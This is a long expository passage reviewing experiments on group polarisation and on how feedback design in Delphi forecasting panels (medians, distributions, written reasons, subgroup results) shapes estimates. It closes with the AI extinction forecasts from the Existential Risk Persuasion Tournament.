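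The two psychological theories don't necessarily predict a shift away from 50% either. Somebody can know five reasons to worry about a volcano and none to feel reassured, and still answer 3% because eruptions are rare. On a panel of such people, most of the new arguments will push estimates up, towards 50%. Social comparison would also push them up if the members admire people who take the danger seriously, but down if they admire people who don't exaggerate.

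Lamm and colleagues' 1970 experiment shows that the shift in a group's answers depends on the question. They asked students for the lowest chance of success they would accept and for an estimate of the chance that the risky option would work. In nine groups that discussed the estimate, the average estimate fell from 47% to 40%. In the seven groups that discussed how much risk to accept, the average estimate fell from 52% to 43%. Discussing acceptable risk made students more willing to take the risky option but less hopeful that it would succeed.

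Averages on both sides of 50% fell by a similar amount, so polarisation away from 50% describes those estimates poorly. These are averages over ten dilemmas, and single dilemmas may have behaved differently. The researchers thought the groups had spent their time listing what could go wrong. Students who answered again without discussion also became more pessimistic. In one control group, the average estimate fell from 52% to 49% and then 47%. By the last set of answers, the difference between that group and the groups that had discussed the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

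The most direct early test of group polarisation in forecasts is Lamm and Trommsdorff, *Group Influences on Probability Judgments Concerning Social and Political Change*. Male students in Mannheim estimated the probability of 14 hopeful developments by the year 2000, such as a 30-hour working week or peace between Israelis and Arabs. A few months later, 33 of them discussed the items in nine groups and tried to agree on joint estimates, while 13 answered again alone. The group means were on average 19 percentage points from 50% before discussion, and the joint estimates were 28 points from 50%. The students who answered alone became less extreme.

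Lamm and Trommsdorff treated this as further evidence that groups become more extreme, but it is weaker evidence for group polarisation. Their measure counts distance from 50% in either direction, so a group that went from 45% to 70% would count as more extreme even though it had reversed its lean. The members' own first estimates were also 28 points from 50% on average. If each group had adopted the first estimate of a randomly chosen member, the joint estimates would be expected to average the same distance from 50%. Discussion may have had more effect than that, but the result doesn't require it. The average probability across all items hardly changed, and neither did the extremity of individual estimates.

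### What a test must specify in advance

A researcher who chooses the reference point after seeing the results can describe almost any rise or fall in a panel's median as polarisation, so the researcher must choose and justify it beforehand. If the justification is that the organisers selected panellists for their concern about the topic, the researcher needs an estimate from a comparable group that wasn't selected this way. The researcher should also decide whether to define the initial lean, the side of the reference point on which the median starts, for each panel or for the whole sample, and how to treat panels that start too close to the reference point to have a clear lean.

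The choice of average and scale matters just as much. As in the volcano panel, the mean can fall when members only move towards their median. Researchers studying small probabilities should therefore state their main measure beforehand, and the median log-odds is a reasonable choice. They should also calculate how the median would change if members only moved towards the aggregate they saw, and count only a shift beyond that as polarisation.

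The study needs a control group that repeats its estimates without feedback, because people's estimates can drift even then, as they did in Mannheim. It also needs many panels, because members of one panel influence each other, so their revisions are not independent evidence. Lamm and Trommsdorff, for instance, had 33 people in discussions but only nine groups to analyse.

Finally, the questions should include some on which the panel starts above the reference point and some on which it starts below. Polarisation would raise the estimates in the first group and lower them in the second, whereas general pessimism about volcanoes, floods and epidemics would raise them in both.

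## Polarisation when panellists see only other people's positions

In a Delphi panel that returns only a median or a histogram, members never learn each other's arguments. If new arguments cause group polarisation, such a panel should converge without shifting further in the direction it already leaned. If people shift because they compare themselves with others, seeing the numbers alone could be enough to cause polarisation. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested these explanations by showing people each other's choices without the reasons.

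### Choices without arguments

Myers, Wong and Murdoch (1971) made the comparison most directly in *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift*, a small experiment on 138 psychology students at Hope College in Michigan. They put the students into 30 groups of three to five and gave them six dilemmas. As in Stoner's dilemmas, the answer was the lowest acceptable chance of success. Three of the dilemmas usually attracted bold answers and three cautious ones.

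Everyone first answered alone. In ten groups, members then took turns to read out their choices ("3 in 10", for example) and reconsidered them without discussion. Another ten groups discussed each dilemma for up to three minutes but were told not to reveal their choices. The last ten groups did both. The table gives the average answer before and after. The combined shift is the fall on the risky dilemmas plus the rise on the cautious ones, so a positive number means polarisation.

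| What members exchanged | Risky dilemmas | Cautious dilemmas | Combined shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 34.6% to 32.9% | 70.8% to 72.4% | 3.3 |
| Arguments only | 33.1% to 27.1% | 71.0% to 74.7% | 9.6 |
| Choices and arguments | 34.1% to 30.6% | 74.9% to 76.8% | 5.3 |

All three combined shifts were statistically significant, so choices alone produced some polarisation, about a third as much as arguments alone. However, the differences between the three conditions were not significant, and with only ten groups in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real threefold difference. Oddly, groups that exchanged both choices and arguments shifted less than groups that exchanged only arguments. Myers and colleagues suspected that people who had announced a choice in public felt committed to it. Delphi members answer anonymously, so they should feel less of this pressure.

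None of the groups simply answered twice, but a general drift towards risk would not have produced the combined shift, because it would have lowered the answers to both kinds of dilemma and cancelled out. An earlier experiment, *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, found no shift over time among people who had no discussion.

The shift in the choices-only groups is small enough that it could have happened without anyone trying to outdo the others. Suppose five people answer a risky dilemma with 20, 30, 30, 30 and 70%. Their mean is 36%, but their most common answer is 30%. If everyone moves 30% of the way towards that answer, the mean falls to 34.2%. This drop of 1.8 points is about the size of the observed shift. On a cautious dilemma, where the dissenters are more likely to be far below the rest, the same process would raise the mean. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish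 this process from social comparison.

Myers and colleagues tested social comparison in another way. On the risky dilemmas, the students would accept a 34% chance of success on average, but guessed that other students would want about 45%. If people shift because they discover they are less bold than they thought, those who most overestimated their relative boldness should have shifted most. After adjusting for people's first answers, the researchers found correlations close to zero (0.08 to 0.12) between this overestimate and the shift. This counts against social comparison, although a guess about what other students would choose is probably a noisy measure of how bold someone feels.

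The results from the arguments-only groups are also hard to reconcile with the theory. When members of these groups guessed each other's first choices, they were wrong by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 8 points in groups that had heard the choices. Guesses checked against the wrong person's choices were off by 24 points, so members had learned very little from the discussions about who had chosen what. The students still shifted their choices. They also came to see the average student as bolder on the risky dilemmas, which may have caused the shift or resulted from it.

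### Other experiments on risk

*Components of group risk taking* (Teger and Pruitt, 1967) had already found that groups could shift towards riskier choices just by exchanging their choices, though the shift was smaller than when they discussed them. The shift also depended on group size. Both theories can explain this, since a larger group is likely to have more arguments to share and is more likely to include somebody unusually bold.

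*The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking* studied 360 undergraduates in groups of five. Groups that discussed their choices shifted substantially towards risk, whether or not they had to agree on an answer. Groups that had to agree without discussion finished near the average of their members' first choices. The researchers concluded that discussion was necessary and sufficient for the shift.

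The first half of that conclusion is too strong. People who must agree but can't talk have an obvious reason to compromise, and the average is a natural compromise. In Teger and Pruitt's experiment and in the Hope College one, people who only exchanged choices were free to keep their own answers, as members of a Delphi panel are. Those two experiments are therefore a better guide to what a panel would do.

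In the Hope College experiment, people answered before they learned what others thought. Myers removed that first answer in another experiment, *Polarizing effects of social comparison* (1978), in which some participants saw other people's choices before making their own and the rest saw nothing. Those who saw the choices answered more boldly on risky dilemmas and more cautiously on cautious ones than those who saw nothing. If they had only copied the average, the two groups should have given the same answers on average, so at least some of them went further. They may have wanted to outdo the others, or they may have copied the most common answer instead of the average. A lively discussion usually produces a larger shift than seeing other people's choices does.

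Seeing other people's choices has a similar effect on taste. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs online and download the ones they liked. When people could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. A download count contains no argument for a song, but it affects which songs people try. These listeners had not recorded an independent opinion first, and neither had the participants in Myers's 1978 experiment, whereas members of a Delphi panel do.

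### Reasons that people supply for themselves

Burnstein and Vinokur defended the more flexible version of persuasive arguments theory. They argued that other people's choices matter because those choices prompt new arguments, even if nobody states any.

A 1975 experiment controlled what people thought about after learning others' choices. Participants answered a dilemma, and some then saw what others had chosen. Before answering again, some participants wrote arguments about the same dilemma, while others wrote about a different one, which left them little opportunity to think about the first.

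| Saw others' choices? | Wrote arguments about | Shifted? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The same dilemma | Yes |
| Yes | A different dilemma | No |
| No | The same dilemma | No |

Only people who saw the choices and could also think about the dilemma shifted. The people in the second row knew exactly where they stood but did not shift, so comparison was not enough. Thinking about the dilemma was not enough either, since the people in the third row did not shift.

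Burnstein and Vinokur had published a complementary experiment in 1973, in which people discussed dilemmas but could not always tell whether a speaker was defending their real choice. Participants still shifted when they heard arguments but could not infer the speakers' positions. The two experiments suggest that people can shift without knowing others' positions, but that they need arguments to do so, which may be ones they think of themselves.

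The 1975 results also fit Sanders and Baron's view that comparison supplies the motive to shift. Someone who wants to be bolder may need a good reason before changing their answer, and the people in the second row of the table had no time to find one. Writing about a different dilemma may also have distracted them from the choices they had just seen, which would weaken comparison as much as it weakened thinking. The experiment shows that people need an opportunity to think, but not whether they use it to look for the right answer or to justify a shift they already wanted to make.

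*What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* reports two further experiments that support the persuasive-arguments theory. In one, people made more extreme choices than they predicted others would, because they felt more certain about their own. The other suggested that people admire extreme choices because such choices imply good reasons. If so, the two theories are hard to separate even in principle. A panellist who sees a forecast of 60% and raises their own may be following someone they admire, but may admire that person because they assume the forecast has evidence behind it.

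Members of a forecasting panel can still come up with their own arguments when the feedback sheet leaves out other people's reasons. RAND's first Delphi panel had about a week between questionnaires, which is plenty of time to think of an explanation for a surprising median. Specialists would probably find that easy because they already know most of the arguments on both sides.

Printed reasons may also have less effect on a panel of specialists who have argued about the same question for years. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, discussion narrowed the gap between opposing camps less when the topic was popular. People had presumably already heard many of the arguments on such topics. The specialists may also have heard many of the arguments on their question, so adding reasons to the feedback could make little difference.

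### Estimates with an admired answer

Someone advising on a risk may want to look bold, but people have a less obvious motive for giving a high estimate of, say, the length of a border. Baron and Roper (1976) created a motive for high estimates using the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. They led participants to believe that seeing a lot of movement was a sign of intelligence. Participants who heard each other's estimates gave larger ones than participants who answered privately.

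This is difficult to explain with persuasive arguments, because nobody gave reasons for their estimates, and it is hard to think what reasons people could have invented for how far a light had moved. The experiment also shows that estimates of a physical quantity can polarise. Since the light never moved, every increase made the group's estimates less accurate.

Panellists can also admire forecasts that lean in one direction. Volcanologists, for example, might admire colleagues who take the danger seriously. Anonymity reduces the reward for giving the admired answer but may not remove it, because people also like to think of themselves as level-headed or responsible.

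Learning what others believe can have lasting effects on more personal beliefs. In two experiments, Stangor and colleagues told European American participants that other people's beliefs about African Americans differed from what the participants had assumed. Participants changed their own beliefs, particularly when the other people belonged to their own group, and the change was still measurable a week later. In a third experiment, people who learned that others shared their stereotypes became more resistant to later attempts to change those stereotypes.

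That third result raises a possible problem for panels with many rounds. A member who sees in round two that most of the panel agrees with them may be less willing to reconsider in round three, even if new evidence arrives. This is only a possibility, because racial stereotypes are very different from forecasts. An organiser who looked only at how far the average moved would miss this effect, because these members would not have changed their estimates.

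### Partisan questions with correct answers

Political facts are a better test for forecasting panels because people are strongly attached to one side, but researchers can check the answers. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, ran two online experiments on factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. Each group contained supporters of only one party. Participants gave a numerical estimate, saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and revised their own. They saw no arguments and earned rewards for accuracy. Control groups answered repeatedly without seeing anyone else's estimates.

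The Democratic and Republican groups' estimates became more accurate, and the two parties' average answers moved closer together, even though neither party saw the other's answers. If like-minded groups polarise, each party should instead have become more extreme and less accurate. The second experiment, designed to strengthen partisan bias, had the same result.

Two groups' estimates can move closer together without any contact between the groups, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true figure is 100. Five supporters of one party estimate 110, 120, 140, 160 and 220, and five supporters of the other estimate 90, 80, 70, 60 and 25. Each person sees only their own party's mean estimate, and those who revise move 40% of the way to it.

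| | Mean of the first party | Mean of the second party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 150.0 | 65.0 | 85.0 |
| The two most accurate members of each party hold firm | 144.4 | 68.2 | 76.2 |
| The two least accurate members of each party hold firm | 156.4 | 61.4 | 95.0 |

In both second rounds, everyone who revises moves towards their own party's mean. When the more accurate members keep their estimates, both means move towards the truth and therefore towards each other. The parties move apart when the less accurate members keep theirs, because the more moderate members move towards them, even though nobody has responded to the other party.

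Before these experiments, there was good reason to expect the pattern in the last row, because people with strong partisan views tend to have more extreme beliefs and may also pay less attention to other people's estimates. Becker, Porter and Centola found that these tendencies were not strong enough to prevent the groups from improving. The movement towards the truth that Dalkey saw in trivia estimates seems to have occurred on political questions too.

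The payments may have helped. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that paying people for correct answers shrinks the gap between Democrats and Republicans even when they see nobody else's answers, which suggests that some partisan answers express loyalty to a party rather than what people believe. Because the control groups had the same incentives, payment alone can't explain why the groups with feedback did better. But the results may not hold in a panel that doesn't reward accuracy, or can't because the outcome is decades away.

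If both parties' estimates are too low, feedback can make both more accurate and still widen the gap between them, since one party may improve more than the other. Researchers therefore need to measure both the gap and the error.

### Political labels in mixed groups

Most forecasting panels show everyone the same feedback, so opposing camps see a combined answer. In *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) studied mixed groups of liberals and conservatives. Participants looked at a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice, forecast the amount of ice in a future year, and saw the average forecast of their contacts before revising their own. Many participants, more of them conservatives than liberals, at first misread the direction of the trend.

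Without political cues, both liberals and conservatives became more accurate, and the difference between them disappeared. When the screen also showed party logos or the political identities of a participant's contacts, people learned less from the same kind of feedback and the two groups remained divided. Participants saw no arguments in any of these conditions, so removing arguments was not enough to prevent division when political cues were present.

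Organisers can therefore do some harm by splitting a histogram into camps, for example by colouring the volcanologists' answers differently from the economists'. Readers of the final report may need this extra detail, but between rounds it lets members see which answers came from their own side. The sea-ice experiment is also a slightly easier test than most long-range forecasting, because it gave participants a graph with a clear trend that a careful reader could follow, and few long-range forecasts come with one.

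Members might also move their estimates away from those of people they disagree with or dislike, which would separate the camps even if accurate and inaccurate members were equally willing to revise. Controlled experiments have confirmed that people move towards the opinions of others who resemble them. But the evidence that large disagreements or dislike push people away is mixed, and some experiments designed to find this effect have not found it.

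*Polarization on Social Media* (2024) simulates users who move either towards the opinions they see or away from them. The two assumptions lead to competing predictions about whether shielding people from opposing opinions increases polarisation. If panellists move towards the opinions they see, showing everyone the full set of answers will narrow a division, but if they move away, it may widen it. Laboratory evidence gives more support to the first assumption, at least for people who have no personal quarrel with each other.

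### What remains without reasons

Removing discussion and reasons reduces polarisation but leaves some of its causes in place. Members no longer hear new arguments, and nobody gains influence by talking more. But members can still follow the most common answer in a skewed group, move towards an answer they admire, or think of their own reasons for a surprising result. In several experiments on dilemmas about risk, these causes were enough to produce small shifts, though not in groups that had to agree on a joint answer.

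When numerical questions had a correct answer and accuracy was rewarded, even politically uniform groups moved towards the truth after seeing only averages. This seems to be at least partly because the more accurate members were less willing to revise their estimates, and not only because members saw no reasons for the other estimates. The same may therefore not happen on questions where nobody has special knowledge.

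If panellists vote yes or no and tend to follow the majority, a 60% majority can easily grow, as it does in Yang and Grenier's model. This is group polarisation, and it can happen without any exchange of arguments. If the same people give probabilities and move towards their mean, nothing automatically pushes them away from 50%. A panel that wants to avoid polarisation should therefore collect probabilities and avoid reducing them to "likely" and "unlikely" on the feedback sheet.

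None of these experiments tested forecasts of very unlikely events, where one panellist may say 0.01% and another 10%. Such forecasts have a correct answer, like the partisan questions, but as with the risk dilemmas, panellists get no timely reward for being right and may admire estimates that lean in one direction. I expect that showing panellists only the distribution of estimates would polarise them less than discussion on these questions too, but the experiments on trivia and politics are not strong enough evidence to assume that it would cause no polarisation.

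## Averages, full distributions and written reasons compared

*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* compares showing people a list of others' answers with showing them only the average, in both cases without reasons. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers put 216 students into 18 groups of 12 and asked them 42 questions, such as the number of marbles in a jar or the population of Tokyo. Each student answered alone, received information about 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 randomly chosen answers from the rest of the group, and answered again. Some groups always saw the answers listed in ascending order, others always saw them listed in random order, and the rest saw only the geometric mean and how many answers it was based on.

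The researchers calculated revision weights on a logarithmic scale, relative to the geometric mean of the answers, whether or not the student saw that mean. They fitted an equation in which the weight is lowest when the others' mean is near the student's own answer and rises as the gap grows. The table shows the weights this equation gives when students see many answers.

| What students saw | Lowest weight | Others' mean is ten times higher | Others' mean is ten times lower |
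|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean only | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| List in ascending order | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| List in random order | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Students gave the average about 1.4 to 2.2 times as much weight as they gave the lists. The researchers suggest this is because a list reveals disagreement. Someone who sees the answers 200, 900 and 40,000 can tell that nobody knows much, but their geometric mean, about 1,900, doesn't show this. Students also trusted an average more when it was based on more answers.

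When students saw just one answer, all three displays were identical, yet those who were used to ascending lists gave it less weight than the others did. The researchers suspect that repeatedly seeing lists had made them distrustful. That explanation doesn't quite fit the students who were used to lists in random order. They had seen just as much disagreement, but gave a single answer almost as much weight as students who were used to averages.

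People revised their estimates more when they saw an average, but individual accuracy improved about equally under all three displays. The median answer became slightly more accurate in the groups that saw lists and didn't improve in those that saw averages. The researchers' model predicts that averages would improve individual accuracy more than lists in groups of 50, but they haven't tested this. They didn't test graphs either, so it is uncertain whether people respond to a histogram as they do to a list.

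### Deliberately biased feedback

Organisers can also choose which answers to show. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) tested whether this could correct people's known tendency to underestimate large quantities. In earlier data, the logarithm of the median answer was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth, so if a group's median is 1,000, the truth is likely to be nearer 1,000^(1/0.9), or about 2,150.

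The team gave 216 students 36 questions whose answers were large numbers. Between rounds, students saw random answers from their group, the answers closest to its median, or those closest to the corrected median. The students did not know that the researchers were selecting answers in different ways.

The group's median became slightly more accurate after students saw random or central answers, and much more accurate after they saw answers near the corrected median. Individual accuracy improved in every condition, but slightly less with random answers. The selected answers were more alike than the random ones, and students gave more weight to answers that agreed with each other. This supports the explanation for the difference between averages and lists, because the same students responded to lists that varied in how much the answers disagreed.

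The correction requires similar past questions with known answers, and a mistaken correction would presumably pull people away from the truth just as effectively. Organisers who want only a better panel answer don't need to bias the feedback, because they could apply the correction openly after the last round. When Jayles and colleagues applied the same correction directly to the students' first answers, the median improved by a similar amount, although the individual answers became less accurate.

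The experiment also suggests that printing a few "typical" answers on a feedback sheet would make the panel look more united than it is. Members would then probably move further towards the group.

### Statistics compared with reasons

In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright had some people repeat their forecasts without feedback, showed others means and medians, and showed a third group other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. People in this group were less inclined to change their forecasts than those in the other two, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. People who saw statistics or nothing made larger changes, which did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

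Rowe and Wright concluded that social pressure changes more opinions than information does, but that information changes them for the better. The results support the claim about information more clearly than the claim about social pressure. People who simply answered again, with no average to pressure them, also changed their answers more than those who read reasons. Reading reasons may have discouraged people from making a fresh guess.

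The 1996 experiment replaced statistics with reasons, whereas most organisers would add reasons to the statistics. Rowe and Wright cite a 1974 study by Best as some evidence that this combination can produce more accurate judgements than averages alone. In 1982, however, Boje and Murnighan gave panels some written arguments and found that feedback was no better than asking people to answer again. Rowe and Wright attribute this to the choice of panellists and task, which is possible, but they proposed that explanation after the result was known.

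Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, gave experts in a real Delphi study either summary statistics with reasons or reasons alone. The two groups changed their opinions by similar amounts. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, however, agreement developed differently between the groups, mainly because it fell among experts who saw only reasons. More experts dropped out of the group that also saw statistics. Experts said they wanted both kinds of feedback, though they found reasons somewhat more useful.

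The drop in agreement is not necessarily a bad result, because a good argument can persuade some members and not others, leaving the panel more divided even if the persuaded members are right. The difference in drop-out is a bigger problem for comparing the conditions, because experts who dislike seeing themselves outside the majority may be the ones who leave.

### One's own group or both groups

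Health researchers have run randomised trials to test whose answers panellists should see between rounds. They use Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets, agreed lists of the outcomes that every treatment trial for a given condition should measure. Patients and health professionals rate the importance of each possible outcome, and often disagree.

Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, studied surveys on bowel cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and the information to give patients before oesophageal cancer surgery. Participants rated each item from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either their own group's results or patients' and professionals' results side by side. In total, 676 people completed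 both rounds.

The type of feedback did not affect how many ratings people changed or how far they moved them. But patients and professionals who saw both groups' results agreed on whether to keep 74% to 94% of the items, depending on the survey, compared with 65% to 82% among those who saw only their own group's.

Panelists can change their ratings by the same amount but end up with different levels of agreement, because the changes may be in different directions. Suppose patients give an item an average rating of 8 and professionals give it an average of 5. A professional who rated it 6 and sees only the professionals' average may lower their rating to 5. If the same professional also sees the patients' average, they may raise it to 7. Both changes are one point, but only the second brings the two groups closer.

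The choice of feedback may also affect the final list. Between 3% and 22% of items passed the threshold in one feedback condition but not the other. Some of these differences would have arisen by chance, as they would between any two halves of a panel.

These trials measure agreement rather than accuracy because, as Brookes and colleagues point out, there is no correct core outcome set to compare the results with. The same limit applies to the trial that MacLennan, Lam and Williamson (2015) describe in *Are patients and health care professionals influenced by each other's’ opinions*. They assigned participants in a prostate cancer survey, which began with 118 patients and 56 clinicians, to three feedback strategies and planned to compare the resulting core outcome sets.

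Repeating information that panel members already have seems to have little effect on their ratings. *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development* reports a randomised comparison in which some participants saw the median score for every item, while others also saw a summary of the five top-rated items. The summary made little difference to how many people gave those five items a high priority.

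### What reasons add and what they cost

Suppose ten engineers estimate the chance that an old bridge will have to close within a year. Nine answer between 2% and 5%, and one answers 40%. The tenth engineer may have seen an inspection report about a cracked cable, or may have misread the question as asking about the next ten years. A histogram of the answers looks the same in both cases, so the other nine can't respond differently to each. If the median is 3% and everyone moves 30% of the way towards it, the tenth engineer's estimate drops to 29% in either case.

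The tenth engineer could resolve the disagreement by explaining the 40% estimate in one sentence. If the reason is a cracked cable, the other nine should raise their estimates. If the tenth engineer misread the question, that engineer should abandon the 40%.

Rowe and Wright expect experts to resist statistics whose value they can't judge, and worry that people who know little may move towards an average of equally uninformed guesses. A 1971 study they mention, by Jolson and Rossow, fits this worry. Panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions.

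Sharing written reasons also exposes panel members to new arguments, which is one of the main causes of group polarisation. If all ten engineers give a reason, each of the nine will read eight more reasons to think the bridge is safe and only one to think it isn't. They may reasonably lower their estimates if those eight reasons are sound and independent. But if all eight rely on the same maintenance record, the panel will count one piece of evidence eight times.

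Sharing only statistics prevents this, except with arguments members think of themselves. It is therefore safer when most members rely on the same few arguments and nobody has special knowledge. Sharing reasons is more valuable when members know different things. An organiser often can't tell which kind of panel they have until they read the reasons, so it makes sense to collect them in the first round even if members may never see them.

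### Evidence from small-group debate

Discussion doesn't always make estimates worse, even though it can polarise groups. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested its effect in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, with 5,180 members of an audience in Buenos Aires. Working alone, each person first answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

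Discussion reduced individual error by 31% on average. The average of the revised answers was also more accurate than the average of the first answers. On the four questions that groups hadn't discussed, the error of the average fell by less than 3%, so answering a second time can't explain much of the improvement. The average of four groups' joint answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

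But one group's joint answer was not significantly more accurate than the average of five independent first answers. Discussion made the typical group less biased, while the groups' revised averages ended up further apart than their original ones. An invented example shows how these changes can cancel out in one group but not in several:

| | Bias | Standard deviation between groups | Expected squared error, one group | Expected squared error, average of four groups |
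|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 4 | 2 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| After discussion | 2 | 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Averaging four groups' estimates cuts the variance between groups to a quarter but leaves their shared bias unchanged. An organiser with 40 specialists might therefore do better with eight separate panels of five than with one panel of 40, although this is an inference from trivia questions.

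Navajas and colleagues call the growing distance between groups "group polarization". This distance shows that groups moved in different directions, but not that each moved further in the direction it already leaned. A persuasive member in each group could also drive the groups apart, whichever way each group leaned at first.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the joint answers by combining the first answers in seven simple ways, such as taking the median or giving confident people more weight. All seven were less accurate than the joint answers. When another 100 people repeated the experiment in a laboratory, they rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest as a description of how they had reached agreement. This suggests that the arguments helped, but no comparison group exchanged only numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much.

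Other comparisons are less favourable to discussion. Graefe's *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which 227 people answered ten factual questions with percentage estimates. Delphi was as accurate as a face-to-face meeting on eight questions and more accurate on two. Rowe and Wright also reviewed studies comparing Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which members talk between private estimates. Two studies found the nominal groups more accurate, three found no notable difference, and one found Delphi more accurate. Written reasons may therefore provide much of the benefit of discussion without giving the most talkative members extra influence.

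### Choosing what to show

The experiments support some choices about feedback better than others.

| Choice | Suggested default | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median | Median | Inference from arithmetic |
| Aggregate alone or with the spread | With the spread | Experiments with lists of estimates; inference for histograms |
| One panel or subgroups | Separate results for different kinds of expertise, combined results for rival camps | Randomised trials of agreement; an experiment on political labels |
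| Linear or logarithmic axis | Logarithmic when answers differ by powers of ten | Inference |
| Reasons | Include them, with each distinct reason printed once | Experiments for including them; inference for how to print them |
| Members' own first answers | Print them on the next form | Randomised trial of opinion change, not accuracy |

The median is the safer aggregate because it doesn't drift when members merely move towards it, and a few extreme answers barely affect it. Adding the spread should make members less eager to follow the median. In the comparison of averages and lists, this didn't make individual answers less accurate.

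Combining subgroups can make the panel's answer depend on how many people from each group took part. If patients give an item an average of 8 and professionals an average of 5, a panel of 150 patients and 50 professionals has a mean of 7.25. With 50 patients and 150 professionals, the mean is 5.75. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, warns that combined feedback also hides disagreement between the groups.

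Brookes and colleagues showed that people agree more when they see both groups' results than when they see only their own. In the sea-ice experiment, liberals and conservatives learned less when they could see political labels. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the sea-ice experiment compared labelled feedback with unlabelled feedback. Patients and doctors also have less reason to distrust each other than political opponents do. Showing each group's results separately is therefore sensible when the groups know different things, but risky when the labels mainly identify which side an answer comes from.

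On an ordinary axis from 0% to 100%, answers of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% all fall in the first hundredth of the chart, so members may not notice that they differ by factors of ten. A logarithmic axis would space them evenly. It may also lead members with very low estimates to raise them by less, if they judge by eye how far to move, but this is untested. Labels such as "1 in 1,000" would make the logarithmic axis easier to read, and Rowe and Wright recommend asking for estimates as frequencies rather than as probabilities or odds.

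Printing the same number of reasons for each side can make a weak case look as strong as a good one, but printing everything members wrote lets the majority repeat itself. Organisers can avoid both problems by merging duplicates and keeping every distinct reason, including those that only one person gave. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and minority opinions have some protection. A panel may also need to be smaller when feedback is more detailed, since members have to read it all.

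In *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, Meijering and Tobi (2018) randomly assigned experts to feedback that either included or omitted their own first ratings. Experts who didn't see these ratings changed their opinions more often and apparently moved further towards the group. Showing members their first answers therefore helps them hold on to their own judgement, although the trial did not establish whether this makes them more accurate.

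Organisers should also save every first-round answer, even if members later replace it. Without these answers, nobody can calculate revision weights or tell whether a narrow final spread reflects early agreement or later convergence.

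## AI extinction forecasts in panels that argued

The randomised trials of feedback changed one feature at a time, such as whether panellists saw their own earlier ratings. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting tournament on human extinction, combined numerical feedback, arguments, teams and prizes. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other threats, and disputed one another's answers. Their forecasts differed most, in percentage points, on AI, and they still disagreed about it at the end.

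The Forecasting Research Institute, which develops and tests forecasting methods, ran the tournament. Roughly half the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or other dangers. Everyone had to answer the extinction questions, whatever their field. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000.

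### Four stages

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants gave a forecast and their reasons at every stage.

| Stage | Who worked together | What was new to members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | The questions and briefing material |
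| 2 | Superforecasters with superforecasters, experts with experts | The forecasts and reasons of people like themselves |
| 3 | Superforecasters and experts in merged teams | The forecasts and reasons of the other kind of participant |
| 4 | The merged teams | Other teams' forecasts |

Everyone started independently in the first stage, as a Delphi panel requires, except that the briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. The list may have influenced the AI experts, whose first median was 6%. It can't have determined everyone's answer, because the superforecasters had the same list and their first median was 0.5%.

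The organisers could not reward correct forecasts of extinction by 2100, so they paid participants for other things. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. Participants could also earn money for accurate short-range forecasts and, under a method called reciprocal scoring, for predicting other participants' answers. These incentives gave them a reason to study each other's numbers that members of an ordinary Delphi panel don't have.

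### How far the medians moved

The table shows the median probabilities for AI by 2100, with three measures of the distance between the groups.

| | Extinction, first stage | Extinction, final stage | Catastrophe, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

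The experts' median estimate of extinction halved, and the superforecasters' fell by about a quarter. The gap between the groups also halved in percentage points, but it shrank by only 18% in log-odds. Karger mentions both readings and leans towards the view that there wasn't much convergence. The change is statistically significant if one treats teammates' forecasts as independent, but he puts little weight on that because so much else was happening at the same time.

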